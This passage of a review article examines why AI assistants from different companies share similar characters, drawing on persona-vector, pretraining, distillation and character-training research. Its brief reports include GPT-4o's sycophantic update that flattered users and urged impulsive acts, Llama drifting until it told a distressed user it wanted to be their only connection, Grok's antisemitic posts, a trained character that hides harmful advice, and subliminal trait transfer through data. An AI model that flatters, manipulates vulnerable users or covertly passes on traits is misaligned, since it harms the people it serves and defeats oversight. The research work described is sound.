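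Lu and colleagues next used principal component analysis, a method for finding the main ways in which a set of vectors differ. If $v_r$ is the vector for role $r$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average over all roles, the first component is the direction $u$ that captures the most variation:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_r \left[u \cdot (v_r - \bar{v})\right]^2$$

Each component after the first captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, were enough to account for 70% of the variation between roles.

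Activations can't be compared directly between models, because the same position in each model's list of activations can represent different things. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated how closely each role vector pointed along the first component in each model, then correlated these scores, or loadings, between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. In all three models, the first component separates roles like evaluator and analyst from roles like bard and ghost.

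The models were less alike on the later components. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. In Qwen and Llama, this component runs roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. For the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and neither model correlated much with Gemma.

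Lu and colleagues also recorded each model's activations when it answered as itself, the default assistant. They scaled each component so that the roles' positions ran from 0 to 1. The default assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. They called the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis, and found that it closely matched the first component. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more willing to claim a human name and life story.

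### Why a shared axis doesn't mean a shared character

The correlation of 0.92 shows that the three models arrange roles in a similar order, with consultants towards one end and ghosts towards the other. It concerns only the positions of the roles, so it would be just as high if one company's assistant were severe and another's were jolly.

The assistants' own positions are somewhat better evidence of likeness, since the default assistant is at the consultant end of the component. But Lu and colleagues measured each assistant's position relative to roles in the same model, so the positions can't show how close two companies' assistants are to each other. Almost any assistant that gives useful answers to ordinary questions would be nearer to a consultant than to a ghost. The component may also partly measure how much a model is pretending, because the role vectors include both full and partial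 performances. All fine-tuned models could share a distinction between pretending and not pretending, whatever their characters.

The later components, where the default assistant sits nearer the middle, leave room for individual character, and Lu and colleagues did find differences. They compared each default assistant with vectors for 240 traits. These were the five closest traits in each model:

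| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| calm | pensive | strategic |
| methodical | educational | patient |
| structuralist | meticulous | diplomatic |
| moderate | earnest | generous |
| conscientious | generous | supportive |

They describe Gemma's assistant as emotionally regulated and systematic, Qwen's as thoughtful and inclined to teach, and Llama's as warm and socially intelligent. No trait appears in all three lists, and only "generous" appears in two. Listing only five of 240 traits exaggerates the differences, because a trait that ranks fifth in one model and sixth in another would appear in only one list. Still, all fifteen traits would suit a considerate professional, which fits the orderly core that Krishna and colleagues found in commercial models.

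None of the three models was among the most capable available, and Lu and colleagues didn't test any with private reasoning. They also suspect that their list of roles misses some kinds of persona.

### Looking for the assistant in base models

To see whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model. The first three components closely matched those of the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The vectors for individual roles were nearly identical in the two models.

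However, Lu and colleagues recorded the base model's activations as it processed answers that the finished model had written in each role. The result shows that pretraining had already taught the model to distinguish a bard's words from a consultant's. It doesn't show that the base model would produce the assistant's character by itself, and using identical text for both versions probably made them look more alike.

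A second experiment avoids this problem by having base models write the text. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, at several strengths. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each strength. With the axis added, both models more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and mentioned more agreeable traits, but they mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often.

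This is better evidence that the assistant draws on helpful human characters from the pretraining text. The push also affected the two models differently, with Gemma describing itself as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama describing itself as less creative and curious. Even the effects they shared came from a push that Lu and colleagues derived from the finished assistants, so the base models weren't producing them on their own.

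Some traits become available early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) traced evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's activations when it wrote as a character with the trait and as one with the opposite trait. The difference was a persona vector, which they could add to a model's activations to strengthen the trait.

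The researchers could extract working trait vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, though humour took much longer. Vectors from early checkpoints also strengthened the same traits in the finished assistant. They found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus 8B, a model with different pretraining data. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it shows.

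For the question of character, though, how much a model expresses a trait matters most. Two models can both represent flattery even if one flatters constantly and the other hardly ever does. Any model that learns from enough human writing will probably learn the difference between rude and polite speech, so finding such vectors in different companies' models is unsurprising. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that adding the vectors for evil and sycophancy had less effect after DPO, which suggests that preference training helps determine how strongly a model expresses those traits.

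### Changing the text used in pretraining

A model's pretraining text can affect the character of the finished assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score, a measure of harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects but didn't remove them.

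This experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing models, because Tice and colleagues chose what to change. It supports the idea that models learn what character an AI assistant has from pretraining text. If several companies use much the same text about AI, that text could explain some of the likeness between their assistants. But the experiment covers only good and bad conduct, which is one part of character, and the researchers added far more text of one kind than a company would collect by chance.

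An effect of pretraining can also stay hidden until post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, such a model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared only after SFT designed to bring out the persona. Researchers who find no trace of an assistant's character in a base model therefore can't rule out pretraining as a cause.

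### Swapping base models and fine-tuning data

Pretraining could make companies' models alike if they pretrain on some of the same text. It could also make the models differ, since no two companies use exactly the same text, model design or training process. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between base models. They trained OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B on each of two instruction sets, three times per combination, to distinguish real effects from random variation.

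The researchers tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, which are consistent errors of judgement. One is anchoring, where a model that has just seen the question "more than 74%?" may choose a higher figure than it otherwise would. They then checked whether the models' bias scores grouped more closely by base model or by instruction set. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction set and 0.014 for random grouping.

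Base models therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data, though at 0.104 the groups were still loose and overlapped a good deal. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned. For these biases, pretraining helped preserve *differences*, even between models fine-tuned on the same instructions.

Manner seems to respond more strongly to fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, their classifier could hardly tell the two models' responses apart. Values may also depend heavily on the examples used in SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models took on the mix of values in their SFT examples. Training on widely used preference data then had little further effect on those values, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar ones. When the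 researchers made the answers differ more in the values they expressed, preference training could override the values from SFT.

These results suggest that pretraining supplies familiar images and a wide choice of personas, and can leave lasting biases in judgement. The assistant's manner and values seem to depend more on the answers developers train it to give. Two companies could therefore start from quite different base models and still produce assistants with much the same manner if their fine-tuning examples were alike.

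## Checking for shared data and copied answers

Fine-tuning examples can become similar across companies when developers train on the output of each other's models, as happened with OLMo 3, the open model behind much of the evidence on training stages. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Think line on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. It then trained the Instruct line on about 2.2 million examples, including answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues note that a GPT model also judged some of the Instruct line's preference pairs. If OLMo 3 sounds like ChatGPT, training on GPT models' answers may be part of the reason.

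Similarity between assistants is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general if some companies trained their models on another company's answers. If nine companies had independently produced a tidy, mild assistant, something general in fine-tuning would probably lead to that character. But if eight of them had used answers from the ninth's model, the similarity would mostly reflect how one company trained one model, even though users would meet the same character in both cases.

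### Shared examples and rival teachers

Developers often reuse public fine-tuning sets. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists the training data of several open models. The OLMo 2 models and a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B were fine-tuned on related versions of the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. Shared data can make models hard to tell apart, as it did for the two models that Sun and colleagues trained on the same ChatGPT conversations. The effect would presumably be weaker for companies that share only some of their examples.

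Some companies also train on a rival's answers without permission. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly reported distillation on an industrial scale, though these three companies are not neutral. A company can copy a model's skill at mathematics without copying much of its tone, but a model trained to imitate a rival's everyday chat would learn the greetings, caveats and layout of the answers as well as their content.

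Distillation explains less of the similarity between models from the largest American companies, because legal constraints limit copying between them. For this reason, Rawat and colleagues built their controlled experiments largely from separate American model families. Yet the most similar pair in Krishna and colleagues' trait test was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Either the copying was indirect, or something else made these two models alike.

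### Judges and raters

A model can also pick up another model's manner by being trained on that model's grades. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. To turn it into a conversation partner without using modern chat transcripts, they first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then applied DPO to the model's own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging how well each one followed instructions. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

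After this reinforcement learning, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles". Levine and colleagues give this as an example of how AI feedback makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. It is a single remark, without a count of lists before and after, and the regular structure of the old reference books may also have contributed. But it suggests that a judge can teach an orderly layout to a model that has seen hardly any modern text. If several companies used the same judge, their models could learn the style it rewards even with different base models and examples.

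Preference data can carry a trait that no one would notice by reading it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which gives each preference pair a weight:

$$w = \left[\log p(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log p(y^- \mid x, s)\right] - \left[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $s$ is an instruction that gives the teacher model some trait. The weight measures how much the instruction increases the teacher's leaning towards the preferred answer. The researchers used these weights to select pairs, then used DPO to train the teacher and four other models on them, including models from Meta and Alibaba. The trait grew stronger in all five. Because the researchers selected the pairs deliberately, the result doesn't show how much a trait spreads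 when a company simply uses a model as a judge.

Human raters could have a similar effect if companies hire the same people, since someone who likes a warm opening at one company will presumably like it at another. Companies seldom say who rates their answers, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. Some ratings may also come from chatbots, if raters use them to do their work, as Xu and Malkin suspected many of their survey participants did.

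### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Companies pretrain their models on largely the same web text, which has included chatbots' answers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A base model trained on many of these answers may tend to write like an assistant because it is imitating another company's earlier fine-tuned model. The similarity would then look like an effect of pretraining, even though fine-tuning had shaped the answers being imitated.

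Chatbots' remarks about themselves are still rare in the pretraining collections researchers have searched. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection from 2020. The phrase is rare in Dolma v1.7, a later collection used for OLMo models, and thousands of times more frequent in the SFT and preference data the paper examines. Assistants therefore seem to learn it mainly in post-training. But searching for this phrase misses most chatbot text, because a recipe or cover letter written by ChatGPT seldom mentions that a chatbot wrote it.

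Developers also deliberately include assistant text in the training data for base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later phase of base-model training on 100 billion tokens, which include instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. This weakens some of the evidence for pretraining as a cause. The OLMo base models that already favoured common one-word answers and stock metaphors had been trained on examples of assistant behaviour, so those preferences may not come from ordinary human writing alone.

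However, when Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful human professionals. Both models date from 2024, so their training data could have included plenty of chatbot text. If they were mainly imitating chatbots, more of the completions would probably describe an AI.

### Models that give the wrong name

Users sometimes find that a model's answers name the wrong company as its developer. When answers from Spark, a model made by the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI, people suspected that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT. iFlytek denied this and blamed widely used training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case and reports similar confusion in seven of the 27 models tested.

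Li and colleagues also compared the models' outputs. Models that gave the wrong name wrote quite differently from the models they named, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination (confident invention) rather than copying. This is good evidence against relabelling, but it doesn't rule out partial copying, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's conversations may learn the name "ChatGPT" and still write differently overall.

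Later models also misidentify themselves, but at very different rates. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026; a different Krishna from the one behind the trait test) used trick prompts and up to three follow-up questions to draw out 16 models' identities. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identities. If so, a company can correct the name a model gives without changing any manner the model copied from another, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model was trained independently.

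A wrong name is also weak evidence of copying. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o was easily led to identify itself as Claude. When asked whether it was Claude, Gemini typically answered yes and named Anthropic as the company that trained it. Models' answers tend to follow a question's assumptions, so a leading question alone may produce a wrong name.

### Finding a model's teacher

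Rawat and colleagues developed a more direct test for distillation, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they collect answers and measure how predictable those answers are to both versions. With $\ell$ as the average loss per token, which is lower for more predictable text, the teacher's score is

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{later}}$$

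Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.20 under the earlier version and 0.90 under the later one, while teacher B's have losses of 0.70 and 0.65. B's answers are still more predictable under the later version, perhaps because they are written more simply. But the loss fell by 0.30 for A's answers and only 0.05 for B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

The method relies heavily on the comparison with an earlier version. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small models, each on answers from one of three teachers, and the method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Without the earlier version, the loss alone picked the right teacher in 29% of cases when the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, and never for the other two. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven released models known to have learned from it.

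The method again ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among possible teachers when applied to QwQ-32B. Rawat and colleagues call this result preliminary because real models may have several teachers that have also learned from each other. If the result is right, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that taught OLMo 3 Think, were not independent sources either.

The method would be hard to use on the assistants people complain about. It needs the probabilities that a model and its earlier version assign to a text, which outsiders can't obtain for many commercial models. The method also no longer identified DeepSeek-R1 when Rawat and colleagues hid its reasoning and kept only its final answers, and closed reasoning models often show only a final answer or a summary. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) proposes a method that needs only texts from the suspected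 student and teachers, which would suit closed models better.

A model can also descend from another by starting from its weights (its learned parameters), and a different test looks for signs of that. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used forty one-word answers to identify which of 94 models had given them, and was right 92.5% of the time. Models agree on most such answers, but each has a few unusual ones that it keeps repeating. Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, although the company has said that the model's successor, Palmyra x6, builds on another developer's GLM-5.2. As Parikh points out, the match shows only that the two models answer alike. A hidden system prompt may also affect Palmyra X5's answers, since a one-line question to it uses 243 input tokens.

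### Traits passed through unrelated data

Copying might spread character even through text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any that referred to the animal. A student model trained on the remaining lists developed the same preference. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and later experiments have extended it to more complex behaviour. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on number lists learned to reply in French after a female name, though the lists contained neither names nor French.

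The trait transfers only if teacher and student share a base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the finding. In Cloud and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters in some direction. If a student with the same starting parameters learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, its parameters tend to move in a similar direction, so it tends to acquire the trait. For a model with different starting parameters, the same outputs would have no such connection to the trait. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

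Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the condition isn't absolute. They trained many small student models on number lists from biased teacher models and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
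|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models. Traits did transfer between unrelated models, but the effect was usually tiny. In general, traits passed more consistently and with less training when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. A rival company would rarely have access to those probabilities. Most of the detailed tests by Tang and colleagues used a model with 160 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial assistant.

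Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for the similarity between OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants, which presumably have separate base models. It could explain some similarity between successive models from one company, or between two companies' models when one company builds on the other's weights, as Writer did with GLM-5.2. When a company trains on a rival's ordinary answers, its model can learn the rival's manner from the text itself, without subliminal learning.

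### How many independent models there are

All this borrowing has a statistical cost. Suppose a researcher measures how much more orderly fine-tuning makes each of $n$ models and takes the average. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

An average of $m$ independent results has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

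$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.5)$, or 1.8, independent models. If single results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine independent results has a standard error of 3.3 points, while the average of these nine has a standard error of 7.5 points. An average rise of 8 points would be convincing if the results were independent, but with this much correlation it could easily be chance.

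Adding more correlated models hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the 105 models in Parikh's census would count as only 1.98 independent ones, and no number of models could count as more than 2. At a correlation of 0.1, nine models would count as 5 independent ones.

The right value of $\rho$ is unknown. It should measure how far the models' results rise and fall together because they share data, teachers or judges. The 0.763 that Krishna and colleagues found between trait rankings doesn't measure this, because models could have similar rankings even if every company had worked alone. The formula also treats all pairs alike, although models have stronger ties within a family than outside it.

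Researchers can unknowingly count the same model twice if a service runs it under another model's name. Parikh checked 96 services that offered open models through OpenRouter and found that 92 matched the model listed. One listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4.

### Tests that could rule copying out

One test is to fine-tune a base model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and see whether the familiar assistant still appears. Kirk and colleagues did part of this test by applying RLHF to LLaMA 7B, which meets that condition. RLHF still made the model's summaries more alike, so a single model can become more repetitive without training on chatbot text. They didn't test whether several such models would develop the same character.

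Models trained on much older text, such as talkie and the one described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), could take this further. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on recent web text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers this twin for controlled comparisons. They compared the two base models' knowledge, language and numeracy, but reported no test of character. Such a test would need to give both models the same fine-tuning, without Claude as a judge. Even then, a difference might come from the decades of human writing that talkie lacks rather than from chatbot text, so a model trained on the Pile would be a better match. Some later text also got past talkie's filter, and the model has knowledge of the United Nations.

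Models with fully open data allow a second test, because researchers can search everything the model learned from. They have begun to do this, for example with the phrase counts in Dolma. Ettinger and colleagues name Apertus and Marin as other models with published data. But open data only reveals borrowing and doesn't prevent it. OLMo 3 is among the best-documented models, and its documentation shows how much of its training data came from other companies' models.

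The third test would pretrain two models on data that differs only in whether it includes chatbot text, then fine-tune both in the same way. Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment comes closest, but they varied text about AI systems, not answers written by them. No one seems to have published the full test. It would be expensive, and it would require finding chatbot text that isn't labeled as such. If a filter caught only phrases like "as an AI language model", most of the assistant's manner would remain in the data, and similar results from the two models would prove little.

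## Checking whether the same methods can produce different characters

The RLHF formula predicts that training makes models alike only when their developers reward the same things. If so, a company could train a sarcastic or gushing assistant with the same algorithms its rivals used to train a mild one.

### Eleven characters from one method

In *Open Character Training*, Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to have 11 different characters. These included sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and sycophantic characters, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice in helpful-looking answers. All three models had already been trained as assistants, so the new training had to replace an existing character.

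Each character begins as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO uses the larger model's answer as the preferred response and the small model's as the rejected one, so every pair pushes the small model away from its existing way of answering.

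The small model next generates 12,000 texts about its new character. Ten thousand are reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 are ten-turn conversations in which it generates both sides. The model is then trained on these texts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is meant to add details that the constitution left out. For example, a version of Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

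When the researchers asked several versions of Llama where to buy steroids, all declined, but in different ways. The sarcastic version joked that the user was planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version talked about rivers carving stone. There were also smaller differences on the trait-choice test. Two similar constitutions, "loving" and "flourishing", both made Llama less arrogant, but the flourishing version was more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic.

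Training different models on the same constitution also made them more alike. Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. After all three were trained on the loving character, their trait rankings became much more similar. Some of that change may be due to GLM 4.5 Air, which was both the teacher model for all three and the judge of their replies. Still, the same method produced either different characters or similar ones, depending on what the researchers asked for.

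Changing a model's character reduced its ability only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the loving versions scored within about two points of the originals, which suggests that a capable assistant doesn't have to be formal and orderly. But the researchers ran these tests on only three characters, which didn't include the sarcastic and impulsive ones. Qwen's loving version also fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *Character training side effects* likewise found that most character-trained models took on the intended values but also changed in unintended ways.

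### How new rewards made GPT-4o flatter its users

No company has published an experiment like this on its main product, but OpenAI came close by accident. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. Its reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

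The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the main signal has weight $w$ and users' ratings have the rest, the honest reply's lead is

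$$w \times 1 - (1 - w) \times 2$$

The honest reply's reward is 0.4 higher than the other reply's when $w$ is 0.8, and 0.2 lower when $w$ is 0.6. If the model starts out giving each reply half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF formula predicts 98% honest replies in the first case and 12% in the second.

The episode is good evidence that post-training can quickly change a commercial model's character. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings, because the update made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

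It also suggests that some characters are easier to produce than others. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a company that relied heavily on them would probably get a more agreeable model. OpenAI's checks before launch had the same weakness. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Preventing flattery took deliberate effort, and other companies could make more or less of that effort.

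### Different characters on sale

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to the new model's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who missed GPT-4o's "warmth and understanding". Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. He restored the old model for paying users and promised to make GPT-5 warmer and give users more control over its personality, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025). The protests resumed when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the host of a podcast with Altman said thousands of messages about the model were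 arriving in the chat.

For those months, OpenAI sold two models that its customers experienced as different characters. The trait rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 support that impression, since they differed from each other about as much as the rankings of rival companies' models did. Demand for a warmer assistant also gives companies a reason to make their assistants different, although it could lead them all to make their assistants warmer.

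ChatGPT's personality settings, such as Cynic and Nerd, are weaker evidence, because users who never open them all get the same default.

xAI has gone furthest in advertising a different default. It introduced Grok in 2023 as an assistant with wit and a rebellious streak. In July 2025, its instructions for the version that replies to posts on X told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler, and xAI apologised and removed the instructions. Because the company blamed instructions and not training, the incident says little about what fine-tuning can do. In Krishna and colleagues' test, Grok 4 Fast's trait ranking had a correlation of at least 0.64 with that of every other model. A company can apparently aim for a rebel and still produce an assistant that mostly prefers the same traits as its rivals, though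 much of that agreement may be about which traits are desirable.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Companies' published guidelines show their aims more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version built on five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care means considering the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, a description that could fit a conscientious professional.

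Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude. Lambert describes the version that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 as a detailed account of the traits and values Anthropic wants, which the company also uses in training. The version published in January 2026 lists curiosity, calm, warmth and directness among those traits. In *Persona selection model*, Anthropic says it trains Claude "to respond warmly and empathetically, and to generally have good character".

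The two companies' aims overlap a good deal. Both want a model that is honest and considerate, doesn't flatter, and accepts human oversight and correction. A model that met either company's aims would probably strike most users as careful and mild.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on whose judgement the model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says its models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for the models to pursue by themselves. Anthropic puts more weight on Claude having good values of its own, within limits set by oversight. This difference would seldom affect routine replies, but it could matter when a user's instructions conflict with someone else's interests. It fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Claude models more often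 expressed ethical responsibility while OpenAI's leaned towards efficiency, although the models they tested are older than these documents.

A company's written aims are a rough guide to how its finished models behave. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). When OpenAI tested how well its models followed the Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Lambert adds that two organisations with similar goals can produce very different models if one tries much harder to meet those goals.

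The guidelines may also be least informative about the cases that would reveal a model's character. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Two companies could agree on every easy example and still leave their models' behavior in hard cases to depend on how training turns out.

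Shared aims explain why the models have similar values better than they explain why the models lay out answers similarly. The October 2026 update dropped much of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, and KIberblick reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. If later GPT models still write tidy lists by default, raters' tastes or older training data will explain this better than OpenAI's written rules.

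### Why companies might want the same character

A company that serves everyone with one default assistant has a strong commercial reason to make it mild. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". A sarcastic assistant would delight some of them and annoy many others, so a company may settle for a manner that few people dislike. Its competitors have much the same customers and would have reason to do the same.

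Companies also have a safety reason to make their models calm and slightly reserved. A model that encourages an angry or distressed user can do harm, and OpenAI said after the flattery episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

There is some evidence that leaving the usual assistant persona is itself risky. Lambert describes a test by Lu and colleagues in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, the model's activations drifted away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, until it told the user that it wanted to be their only connection. Lu and colleagues prevented this by setting a minimum. If $p$ is the position of the model's activations along the axis and $\tau$ is the minimum, the corrected position is

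$$p' = \max(p, \tau)$$

The method leaves activations that are already assistant-like unchanged and raises any that fall below a minimum back to it. This reduced harmful replies with little loss of ability. If other companies keep their models near the same kind of helpful professional for similar reasons, that will limit how theatrical or rebellious the models' characters can be. This is an inference, because nobody outside the companies knows whether their commercial models use such a limit.

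None of these reasons forces companies to choose a single character. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that companies have "major latitude" and can choose from a far wider range of personalities than exists among people. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* adds that the best outcome probably involves AI systems with many different characters.

### Whether a trained character lasts

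All this assumes that companies can change a model's character. If training changes a model's manner only in the kind of conversation it was trained on, different models might still share a default character in other conversations.

*Open Character Training* tested 11 characters by telling models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which character had written each reply. When a character came only from a system prompt, the model often reverted to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Characters from the full training method persisted best on average.

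Another test started each conversation with a reply from the original model and had the character-trained model continue after "Tell me more". The follow-up post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* used the same models and classifier, but had the models work as agents instead of chatting. They used software tools to carry out a task until they sent an email, and the classifier tried to identify the character from the email's text. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. F1 is 1 when the classifier identifies the character correctly for every text, and guessing would score about 0.09.

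| Test | After DPO only | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | – | 0.86–0.94 |
| Continuing from the original model's reply | 0.66–0.84 | 0.86–0.95 |
| Emails sent during agent tasks | 0.18–0.26 | 0.29–0.55 |

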